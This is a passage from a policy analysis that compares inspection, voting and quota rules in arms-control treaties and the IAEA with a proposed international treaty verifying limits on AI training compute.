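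Part X also protects against spying. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team, and the inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. The host may ask the secretariat to leave confidential information out of the final report, but the secretariat decides. If the host agrees, the accuser may send an observer, who can advise the team and talk to the accuser's embassy. The host should normally agree, and the report records any refusal. In an AI dispute, the observer would be the most obvious route for industrial espionage, so even a host that had complied with the treaty might refuse.

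The visit may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. That might be enough time to check servers and power records, but it seems very short for working out what a company did over several weeks from its training code, especially if the company disputes access to each file. The inspectors would have to give the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office.

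### Thirty votes to approve a test-ban inspection

The test-ban treaty is not in force, so no council has ever applied its voting rule. All 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*.

Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives any party the right to request an inspection, as the chemical convention does. But at least 30 of the council's 51 members must then vote for the inspection within 96 hours, or the secretariat stops its preparations. Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away, and they need no particular grounds.

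The accuser and the host may join the discussion but may not vote. If both have seats on the council, the accuser needs 30 votes from the other 49 members, so 20 of them can block the inspection.

The host would have much more warning than under the chemical convention. The director-general would pass on the request within six hours and ask the host for an explanation, which it would have 72 hours to give. If the host used all 72 hours, the council would have at most a day to consider the answer. Inspectors could arrive as late as six days after the request, and by then the host would have known about it for more than five and a half days.

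The treaty also requires a request to be based only on data from the treaty's own monitoring system, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, provides for 321 seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound monitoring stations. A council member who distrusted the accuser could check the shared data for evidence of the suspected explosion.

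The accuser in the running case would have trouble with this rule, because an informant's reports are not technical information. Intercepted messages might qualify, but the treaty requires states to gather such information consistently with international law, and the host could say the interception violated its sovereignty. The accuser could probably show the informant's reports to the council as additional information, but only if other evidence made the request admissible. A compute treaty with this clause would make poor use of the whistleblowers whom both MIRI drafts try to protect.

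After the first vote, the test-ban council would face several more, each within 72 hours:

| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| End it after the first progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to end it | The inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 in favour | It ends after 60 days |
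| Reject the inspectors' recommendation to end it | 34 to reject | The inspection ends |

Opponents of an inspection have less power once it has begun. Twenty-two members can block an inspection from starting, but ending it after the progress report takes 26. The inspectors' opinion carries the most weight at the end, because continuing an inspection against their advice takes 34 votes.

Another clause protects states from harassment by letting them refuse a second inspection on their territory while one is under way. This would be dangerous in a compute treaty. A test-ban inspection could last 130 days with the full extension. If inspectors spent that long at one data centre, the government could refuse inspections everywhere else in the country while a company at another site finished a prohibited run. A compute treaty would need either much shorter inspections or a right to hold several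 at once.

### The rules side by side

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members | 51 members |
| Rule | Stopping vote, 31 votes | Approval vote, 30 votes |
| Members needed to prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Members needed to make sure of it | 11 | 30 |
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council takes no decision | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
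| Grounds for refusal | Frivolous, abusive or clearly out of scope | Any |
| Length of the inspection | 84 hours | 60 days, with a possible 70 more |

On a council of 15, like the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chemical rule would require 12 votes to stop an inspection, so any four members could ensure it went ahead. The test-ban treaty's proportion would require nine votes to approve an inspection, so any seven members could block it. The book's treaty probably requires eight votes to approve one, which is slightly easier for an accuser to reach.

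If the United States and China were the only council members and one accused the other, both treaties' rules would bar both states from voting, leaving no voters. Every inspection would then go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, and none would under the test-ban rule. If the two governments wanted to allow some inspections and block others, they would need other states on the council.

### When an accuser abuses the procedure

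Under the chemical convention, the council judges abuse mostly after the inspection. It reads the final report and considers whether there was a violation, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the council must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the cost, and it may take other measures "to redress the situation".

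The test-ban treaty's penalties, described earlier, include suspending a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The council would consider them if it had refused or ended an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. A request that fell one vote short would not trigger them, which is sensible because many members might have abstained for reasons unrelated to the accuser's honesty.

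A penalty would probably need more votes than an inspection. Article II of the test-ban treaty, as reproduced in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, sets a default of two thirds of all council members, or 34 votes, for matters of substance. Article IV gives no other number for penalties, and the same default would apply to a request that the host correct a violation. Thirty members could therefore send inspectors, but acting against either side afterwards would take 34. This seems better than the book treaty's simple majority for both decisions.

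Neither text defines an abusive request, and an accuser's motives are hard to prove. Charging the accuser for the inspection is also a weak deterrent in the AI case. A rival's training methods could be worth far more than an 84-hour inspection costs, so a government that expected to obtain them would willingly pay. Suspension would be a stronger penalty, but the suspended state could not request an inspection when it had a real suspicion. Under the MIRI drafts, it could still resort to Protective Actions. For a compute treaty, limiting what a dishonest accuser can learn from the visit looks more useful than punishing the accuser later.

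### How the negotiators arrived at opposite rules

The United States once wanted even fewer obstacles to chemical inspections. UNIDIR recounts that in 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft under which a panel of selected states could call for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Some observers believe the proposal was meant to embarrass the Soviet Union, which nobody expected to agree, but in 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated that he would agree.

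American officials now had to think about foreign inspectors at their own sites. The defence and intelligence agencies and the chemical industry took a closer interest. After a long internal dispute, the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure in July 1991. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved. Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening, while Australia, Britain and Japan supported the American proposal against the advice of their own experts.

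Discoveries in Iraq after the Gulf War showed that Saddam Hussein had evaded the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, which strengthened the case for intrusive inspections. Most states came to support short-notice visits to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Australia then proposed a compromise, which the United States accepted, that included British proposals for managed access and for deterring frivolous or hostile requests. Governments that feared spying thus gave up most of their power to keep inspectors out of a site and relied mainly on limits on inspectors' access once inside.

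In the test-ban talks, several of the same governments also wanted protection before inspectors arrived. China proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, up to three weeks for consideration and preparation, and then two phases of inspection, each requiring a two-thirds vote. Russia would have accepted a single two-thirds vote within seven days. India and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultation and then a vote requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use the procedure to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona.

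The United States again argued for quick and simple decisions. France and Britain agreed that speed mattered, because aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases soon fade, but they were more willing to compromise on the voting rule. Pakistan doubted that speed would help much, since a well-hidden test might release hardly any gas. Pakistan's objection is weaker for AI training, where the operator can delete logs on purpose.

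The voting rule also became tied to the rule on evidence. According to the US government's analysis, in a copy held by the Federation of American Scientists, some states wanted to bar national technical means as a basis for requests because countries with better satellites and sensors could use them selectively. The United States insisted on allowing them. The objecting states secured the phrase about respect for sovereignty, which in the American view added no new restriction. A compute treaty would face the same dispute, since few governments could track another country's data centres on their own.

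The last bargain came in the summer of 1996. According to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Acronym Institute, 1997) by Rebecca Johnson, who also wrote UNIDIR's history, Britain, France and Russia were prepared to accept a three-fifths vote if China accepted evidence from national technical means. The United States insisted on a simple majority and considered it a concession to require council approval at all. The chairman's June draft had a simple majority. China, which had just given up its demand to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, wanted two thirds. It was willing to accept 30 votes, which it thought was the minimum needed to stop the United States and its allies from approving an inspection regardless of the evidence. With China's signature at stake, the United States agreed to 30.

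Thirty is halfway between a simple majority of 26 and a two-thirds majority of 34. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, Eastern Europe seven, and Latin America and the Caribbean nine, so these regions together have exactly a simple majority. They would rarely vote together, not least because Russia belongs to the East European group. But even if they all did, they would need four more votes from Africa, Asia or the Pacific to reach 30.

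China's bargaining power helps explain why it did better in 1996 than the opponents of intrusive inspections had in 1992. The chemical convention could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it. By the final bargaining over the test ban, the draft required ratification by all 44 states it named, including China. The difference in ratification rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and any member could have blocked either text there. A council vote may also have seemed more reasonable for the test ban because members would have shared monitoring data to consider. The chemical convention has no comparable worldwide network for detecting secret production, so a council asked to approve an inspection would often have had little to consider besides the accuser's claims.

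A compute treaty would resemble the test ban in the first respect, because it could not work without both the United States and China, and each could set conditions for joining. The available evidence would depend on the site. Meters at a declared data centre could give the council data to judge, much as seismic stations would under the test ban. For an undeclared warehouse, members would again have to rely mostly on some country's intelligence service, and the chemical rule fits that situation better.

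Reopening the chairman's supposedly final draft for China also infuriated India, because nobody would reconsider India's own proposals on disarmament and entry into force. India blocked the treaty at the Conference, and Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it by 158 votes to 3. India's main objections had nothing to do with the inspection vote, but the episode is a reason not to let the largest powers settle a compute treaty's rules privately and present them to everyone else as closed.

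### What governments signed

The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so each has legally accepted that a rival may demand an inspection of any site on its territory. The country to be inspected may not vote on the request, and 31 other states must object to stop the inspection. This weakens the claim that great powers will only join a treaty that gives them a veto. It does not show that they would accept the same rule for AI, where a data centre may hold a company's most valuable secrets and may also serve the military.

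The test-ban treaty shows the terms on which China would sign in 1996, but a signature was not enough to bring the treaty into force. In UNIDIR's view, American negotiators had obtained all their essential requirements on verification, yet criticism of the verification system was prominent in the US Senate's opposition to ratification in 1999. A negotiator of an AI treaty who wins a strong inspection clause may still lose the ratification vote at home, possibly because of that clause.

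A government may also accept a strict procedure because it does not expect anyone to use it. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, partly because formally accusing another state is politically damaging. The three-quarters rule makes it very hard for a council to stop a request, but it does not give governments a reason to make one.

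## Nuclear safeguards and superpower treaties: inspection by agency initiative or by quota

An inspection can begin without one government accusing another before a council. The staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decide which civil nuclear sites to visit. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use without a vote. Inspectors made thousands of visits under these rules, while no government used the challenge inspections available under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the nuclear powers choose which of their sites the IAEA may inspect, and the missile quotas covered little beyond declared sites.

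### Inspections that the agency starts

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. They may make ad hoc inspections to verify the first declaration or a shipment abroad. Routine inspections follow, and these require no suspicion or vote. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure the material, but they may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, though some visits may be unannounced.

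The agreement also limits the time inspectors may spend on routine inspections at each site. For a reactor, the limit is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, it is 30√*E* inspector-days, with a minimum of 450, where *E* is the amount of material in effective kilograms, a weighted unit. A plant with 900 effective kilograms can therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days, and one with four times as much material can receive twice as many.

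A compute treaty could use a similar formula with chips in place of uranium. A square-root formula suits large data centres because inspectors can learn almost as much about 40,000 identical chips as about 4,000 from a random sample of the same size.

When the IAEA considers a state's information or explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the strategic points. It must first consult the state, and any extra access needs the state's agreement. If they disagree, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states, or to arbitration. Choosing three arbitrators can take 60 days before anyone asks the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the third. In that time, the 4,000 chips in the running case could finish eight training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

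The Board can shorten the argument by deciding that action is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration has begun. The state may still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. The agency initiates a special inspection, but a determined host can turn it into the kind of political dispute the procedure might have avoided.

### A day's notice and no vote

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA sought wider powers. Its model Additional Protocol of 1997, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, created a further kind of visit called complementary access. The agency's staff decide when to request it, and the Board does not vote. What they may do depends on the place:

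| Place | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a declared nuclear site | Look around, take samples, measure radiation and apply seals | The protocol offers no alternative |
| Certain other declared places, such as factories making nuclear equipment | Look around, take samples, measure radiation and read production records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
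| Any other place the agency names | Take environmental samples, and look around if these leave the question open | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means |

The agency's rights are weakest at undeclared places, where a government would be most likely to hide something. They are still useful in nuclear inspections because uranium leaves traces. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran after visits in 2019 and 2020. Chips leave no residue showing what they computed, so a right to take swabs would be worthless in a compute treaty. A brief look inside a site would be much more useful because it could reveal a breach of Scher and colleagues' sixteen-chip limit.

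Complementary access normally requires 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. Inspectors already at a site for another purpose can ask to see a different part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The 4,000 chips could do about a seventh of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a day, but only about 1 per cent in two hours. This is a good argument for keeping inspectors at the largest data centres.

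The protocol also sensibly requires the agency to let the state explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. Scher and colleagues could use this rule to settle whether an accuser must seek clarification first.

States keep some control over which inspectors come. The 1972 terms require the state's consent to each inspector, although the Board can consider repeated refusals. Under the protocol, a proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, and the state must provide a visa valid for at least a year. Most of the list of inspectors is therefore ready before a dispute begins, which the MIRI drafts do not guarantee.

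A state may also request managed access to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Complementary access is common enough that a visit need not imply an accusation, and a government can admit inspectors more easily for a routine visit than after a rival has denounced it before a council. Of the agency's 3,011 verifications in the field in 2018, 183 were complementary access visits, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

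In the running case, the accuser could take its intercepts privately to the agency's staff. The IAEA Statute encourages members to share information they think would help the agency. Staff could compare the tip with the data centre's power records and request access without naming the source. But a dishonest government could use the same channel to send inspectors into a competitor's building, and would be harder to punish because nobody outside the agency would know who had started the case.

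Much therefore depends on whether the staff can resist pressure. They are forbidden to take instructions from governments, but the Board controls their work and appoints the director-general for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval. A director-general who hopes for another term has reason to be careful with the states that dominate the Board.

### What the Board decides

The Board's main votes come after the staff have found a problem or a state has refused access. It can find that the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. It can also find that the state has broken its agreement, and must then report this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It may cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of materials. The General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's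 recommendation.

Most Board decisions, including these findings, need only a majority of members present and voting. That is 18 votes if all 35 members vote, but abstentions normally are not counted, so far fewer can be enough. The quorum is two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, so 12 could prevent a vote by staying away. The Statute does not bar an accused state with a seat on the Board from voting.

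IAEA staff can often collect evidence before the Board votes on what it means. This is an advantage over the AI drafts, under which council members must judge a suspicion before anyone has visited the site. A simple majority is easier to defend when the vote is on inspectors' findings rather than an accuser's claim, but if many states abstain, a small number can still decide a serious finding.

### Permanent seats by another name

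No country has a seat on the Board by name. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced state from each of the eight world regions that has no state among the ten. There are currently 13 designated members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms by a regional formula, and elected members cannot serve two terms in a row.

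The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France always qualify under the technology test, and they sit on the outgoing Board that applies it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of these seats, reports that the United States itself spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" around 1970. China has held a designated seat since 1984. The Board recommended the change for China unanimously and without discussion, although it had failed for seven years to agree on more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

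India objected in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new "colonial situation". Other states have made similar complaints since then, with little success. An amendment adopted in 1999 would enlarge the Board to 43 members, but two thirds of the IAEA's members must accept it first. By Mayhew's count, 68 had done so by 2025, when 120 were needed. The amendment also cannot take effect until 90 per cent of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference approve a list placing every member in a region. Twelve members still belong to no region and therefore cannot stand for election.

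The founders of a compute treaty should expect their first council to last for decades. Unlike a fixed list, a technology test would at least let a country gain a seat as its AI industry grew. But the council should use the test to decide its own membership only if there is a published measure, such as the number of registered chips, and even this would give governments another reason to buy chips. In 1988, an IAEA working group examined six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear capacity and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor could produce an ideal Board.

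### Where the nuclear powers keep the agency out

The Additional Protocol's foreword allows each recognised nuclear-weapon state to choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the American version covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities with direct national security significance. The United States also decides when and where managed access applies. Under an agreement published by the UK government (2018), Britain accepts safeguards with similar exclusions and may remove facilities from its list for national security reasons.

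States without nuclear weapons can also choose whether to accept the protocol, because it is an addition to their safeguards agreements. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, of which 144 also had additional protocols. In the other 47, inspectors had only the older powers.

The IAEA shows that many states will let an international staff choose when to inspect, but its main weakness as evidence for a compute treaty is that most of those states had already given up the weapons in question. The United States and China would be in a different position if they still had the largest AI industries and wanted to use the chips for military work. A national security exclusion would let either government move a prohibited training run to a site inspectors could not enter.

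### Quotas between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually admit each other's inspectors to military sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 reduced long-range nuclear forces. Each gave both sides a yearly quota of short-notice inspections:

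| Treaty | Inspections allowed each side per year | Commission for disputes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 20 for three years, then 15 for five and 10 for five | Special Verification Commission | Inspections ended in 2001; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 15 to check declared data and 10 to count warheads on missiles | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Expired in December 2009 |
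| New START | 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 at other listed sites | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Expired in February 2026 |

The INF quotas allowed each side a total of 185 inspections over 13 years, in addition to visits to check the first declarations and watch the destruction of missiles. Under all three treaties, inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, so the host had to keep every listed site ready.

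They did not need to give a reason. The same rule would solve one of the hardest problems in the running case, because the accuser could use its intercepts to decide to inspect the 4,000 chips without ever mentioning the intercepts. To everyone else, the visit would look like one more inspection from the yearly allowance.

The quotas were much less useful against undeclared sites. START I allowed "suspect-site" inspections only at particular listed plants, and these counted towards the 15. A party could also ask for a special visit elsewhere, but the other party could refuse. The two governments relied mainly on satellites and other national technical means to find hidden missiles.

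The United States and Russia took disputes to a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other. This worked for practical questions, such as how inspectors should count warheads under a cover, but it could not force a resolution when one side no longer wanted to cooperate. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia then postponed a commission meeting planned for that November, and it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, having already been extended the one time it allowed.

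A quota therefore removes the council vote, but inspections still depend on the host letting inspectors in. The IAEA's Board can at least find a state in breach over that state's objection, which gives other governments a basis for acting. With a two-party commission, each government publishes its own accusation, and everyone else has to decide which to believe.

### Three inspections or seven

The numbers in these treaties can be political even if they look technical, as an earlier dispute shows. In the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory. The United States had once wanted about 20 and had come down to seven. Neither side would move further. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

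The inspections were meant to settle whether an underground tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear explosion. If instruments had left 70 tremors a year unexplained and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have had about a 4 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have had a 10 per cent chance. If ten of the 70 had been tests, the chance of reaching at least one would have been about 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven. Good intelligence would have improved these odds, but nobody could know by how much.

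Calculations like these can show what a given number of inspections would achieve, but governments must still decide how much risk of cheating to accept and how many foreign visits to tolerate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying, while President Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The negotiators also had not agreed on what inspectors could do at the site. Three thorough inspections might have been worth more than seven restricted ones, but the argument over numbers made that trade-off hard to explore.

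Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same mistake. They would do better to agree on what inspectors may examine, and for how long, before negotiating the number of inspections. If they could not agree, they might follow the 1963 treaty and limit only the activities that governments can detect without inspections. This might mean restricting chip sales and very large data centres but not smaller training runs.

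### A quota for data centres

A quota suits an AI treaty between the United States and China in several ways. Each country could inspect the other a limited number of times without having to persuade a council or expose its sources. Unlike a veto, a quota would also work when relations were poor, provided both sides still wanted the treaty.

The obvious difficulty with a quota is the number of sites. New START's 18 inspections a year covered about 35 Russian facilities. If a country had 300 declared data centres and inspectors chose 18 at random each year, each centre would have a 6 per cent chance of a visit that year.

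The chance of catching a training run could be much lower. An illegal missile would probably still be at the base next month, but after a week-long training run, the chips can be used for other work. If the company could erase its records, inspectors would have to arrive during the right week. With 18 random visits among 300 sites over 52 weeks, the chance of that is about one in 870. If meters kept a year of records that the company could not alter, the chance of catching the run would rise to about one in 17. Reliable records therefore matter much more for an AI inspection quota than for a missile quota.

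Intelligence would help inspectors choose sites better than chance, as it did in the missile treaties, but they would still have to ration their visits. If the accuser had used all 18 by October, a company could start a prohibited run in November and finish long before the quota renewed in January. The accuser would therefore have to keep a few inspections in reserve, leaving fewer for ordinary checks. A treaty could ease this by allowing a party one extra inspection this year in exchange for two from next year's quota.

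A fixed inspection quota also becomes inadequate as the number of data centres grows. A quota tied to the number of declared sites or chips, with a guaranteed minimum, would be better. It would discourage a government from splitting one large cluster into many small sites so that inspectors would check a smaller share of them.

The two countries could reserve a small part of the quota for visits to undeclared sites anywhere, with managed access at military bases. Three such visits a year might deter a hidden data centre more effectively than the 20 visits in the 2025 AI drafts, since a council could block those. Both governments already accept inspections anywhere under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though its council can stop an abusive request.

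### From two parties to fifty

Quotas become harder to manage as more states join. If each of 50 parties could inspect every other party 18 times a year, one country might have to accept 882 inspections a year. Allies could also pool their rights to harass a rival while each stayed within its own limit.

The usual answer is to cap the number of inspections a country must accept. But if the cap is 20 a year in total, the country's allies could use them up on brief, harmless inspections before its rivals requested any. The treaty would need to limit how many inspections any one state could conduct and reserve some for states outside the inspected country's alliance. The INF Treaty had a related rule to protect allied countries where the missiles were based, which barred each side from using more than half its yearly inspections in any one of them.

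Smaller states would also find a quota less useful than the United States or China would. Many lack the satellites or informants needed to decide which data centre to visit, and few could supply enough trained inspectors. They could let an international agency use their inspections for them, and the rule would then begin to resemble the IAEA's.

If a joint commission had 50 members and worked by consensus, any friend of the suspect could block a decision. If it decided by majority vote, the two largest powers would lose the protection that had made the quota attractive to them.

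One compromise would give the United States and China quotas for inspecting each other and let an agency inspect everyone else. This is close to the nuclear arrangement, under which the superpowers checked each other's weapons while the IAEA checked the states that had none. The other parties could reasonably object that the countries with the most chips would face only each other's inspectors. Letting the agency's staff accompany those inspectors and report to all the parties would partly address this objection, if Washington and Beijing allowed it.

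## The record: requests, refusals, votes and exercises

An inspection procedure can fail before, during or after the council's vote. A government may suspect a violation but not request an inspection, the council may reject a request, or the host state may refuse to admit inspectors even if the council approves. Changing the voting threshold would help only in the second case, when a request has some support on the council but not enough to pass.

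Since the early 1990s, governments have many times held back from requesting inspections, and hosts have many times refused entry. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons or test-ban rules, so no council has ever rejected a request, and the thresholds that diplomats fought over in Geneva have never decided a real case. The best evidence comes from other votes by the chemical weapons council, the IAEA's disputes with North Korea, Syria and Iran, and exercises.

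### Why no government has asked

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection, and none has done so since. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

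The council is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, because it is so hard to win a vote there to stop an investigation. The same thing could easily happen under a compute treaty that copied the chemical rule.

One reason is that a request can expose intelligence sources. Tucker's report describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an invented case. In it, American officials suspect a chemical complex in a hostile country because a paediatrician has met a worker from the plant, an intercepted telephone call has caught two managers discussing a shortage of chemicals, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. A request naming the complex would suggest to the managers that someone had listened to their calls, and the police might start looking for the worker. The accuser in the running case has the same problem, because its evidence includes intercepted messages and an informant's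 account.

Governments may also fear retaliation. Any party can request an inspection, so the accused state can answer with a request of its own. Under a compute treaty, the United States and China would feel this fear strongly, because each would have many valuable data centres that the other could ask to inspect.

A third worry is that inspectors will find nothing at a guilty site. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find chemical-filled munitions and might at best discover a pattern of discrepancies. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that a fruitless investigation in Syria by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, would give Syria's ally Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". If inspectors under a compute treaty found 4,000 chips serving customers and no logs from the previous month,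 the accuser would be in a similar position and would find its next request harder to justify.

Governments do not publish their reasons for not requesting an inspection, so nobody can say how much each of these worries mattered. The right to request one may be useful even if nobody uses it, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive anywhere may decide not to build a secret plant. That decision would leave no record. In January 2002 John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, described challenge inspections as a deterrent. Other officials feared that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it. More than two decades without a request are consistent with both views.

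### Syria: inspections that reassured nobody

The threat of inspection did not deter Syria. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons. The last of the declared weapons left the country in June 2014, but chemical attacks continued. One inspector explained that his team could only verify the removal of weapons that Syria had told them about.

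A joint American and Russian plan had promised inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site in Syria. On paper, this gave them more access than a challenge inspection would, and it did not require a formal accusation. The OPCW's council used this easier route in November 2016, when it voted 28 to 4, with nine abstentions, to order inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

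The council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, for a decision of substance. The order received exactly 28, so it would have failed if one supporter had abstained. This shows how an approval vote might work when a suspect has powerful allies, although this was not a challenge inspection.

The inspections achieved little. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would visit Barzah on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a delay, citing security, and the visit took place on 25 February, 37 days after the notice. In that time, the 4,000 chips in the running case could have finished five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The council had demanded access to all buildings and rooms, but the inspectors did not see every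 area.

By March 2018 the OPCW had reported that its two latest inspections at Barzah had found no chemicals on the convention's control lists and no suspicious activity. This settled little, because most of the chemical attacks in Syria used chlorine, which is not on those lists because it has many lawful uses. A stock of chlorine breaks the convention only if someone intends to use it as a weapon. AI chips in a declared data centre raise the same difficulty, since they also have many lawful uses.

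On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including Barzah. Greengarden argues that they should instead have requested a challenge inspection, which provides for an observer, sampling and traffic records.

He is right that 12 hours' notice would have been a large improvement on more than five weeks. But Syria would have kept the first traffic records itself, and it had already shown that it could use the war to delay a visit. A third clean result would probably have changed few minds in Washington, where officials already trusted their own intelligence over the inspectors' findings.

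A vote would not have stopped the request either. When the council voted on Syria in July 2020, 12 members opposed the decision or abstained. Twelve votes to stop a challenge inspection would have been 19 too few, though the council's membership had changed since 2018.

### A veto, and a way round it

OPCW fact-finding teams could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW could name the attacker, and in October 2017 it blamed Syria for a sarin attack. On 16 November, shortly before the investigation's mandate expired, 11 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council voted to renew it, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The next day Russia also vetoed a 30-day extension that 12 members had supported.

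In this case, the voting rule was the obstacle. Twelve of 15 votes would meet every approval threshold considered earlier for a hypothetical 15-member council except consensus, the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The states that had lost took the question to the conference of all the convention's parties, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two thirds of the members present and voting, which was 71 votes. It would have failed if the rule had required even a majority of all 193 parties.

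In April 2020 the new team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. On 9 July the council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. The decision needed 28 votes. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to sit on the council.

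Changing the rule therefore led to findings and a penalty that the Security Council would never have approved. The penalty came four years after the attacks, and the Syrian government did not respond by opening its sites. The lesson for a compute treaty is to let a second body act when the first cannot, though that body would have to work much faster than this one did.

### Accusing Russia

Russia's position is closer to the one the United States or China would have under a compute treaty. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury, which required neither a council vote nor Russian consent. The tests confirmed what the poison was but could not show who had made it. Britain did not request an inspection of any Russian laboratory.

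Russia proposed a joint investigation instead. On 4 April 2018 six council members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against it and 17 abstained. The vote was not about inspecting a Russian site, but it suggests that Russia would have struggled to gather the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. The 17 abstentions also suggest that many governments would avoid taking sides between major powers, which helps the suspect when an inspection requires a vote of approval.

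In August 2020 a similar nerve agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The following year, 45 states put formal questions to Russia under the convention's clarification procedure, and Russia answered with questions of its own. Any of these states could have requested a challenge inspection, but none did, perhaps because an accuser must name a site, and a few grams of poison could have come from any of several laboratories. A large training run is a better target for such an inspection, because it needs thousands of chips in a known building or a few linked ones.

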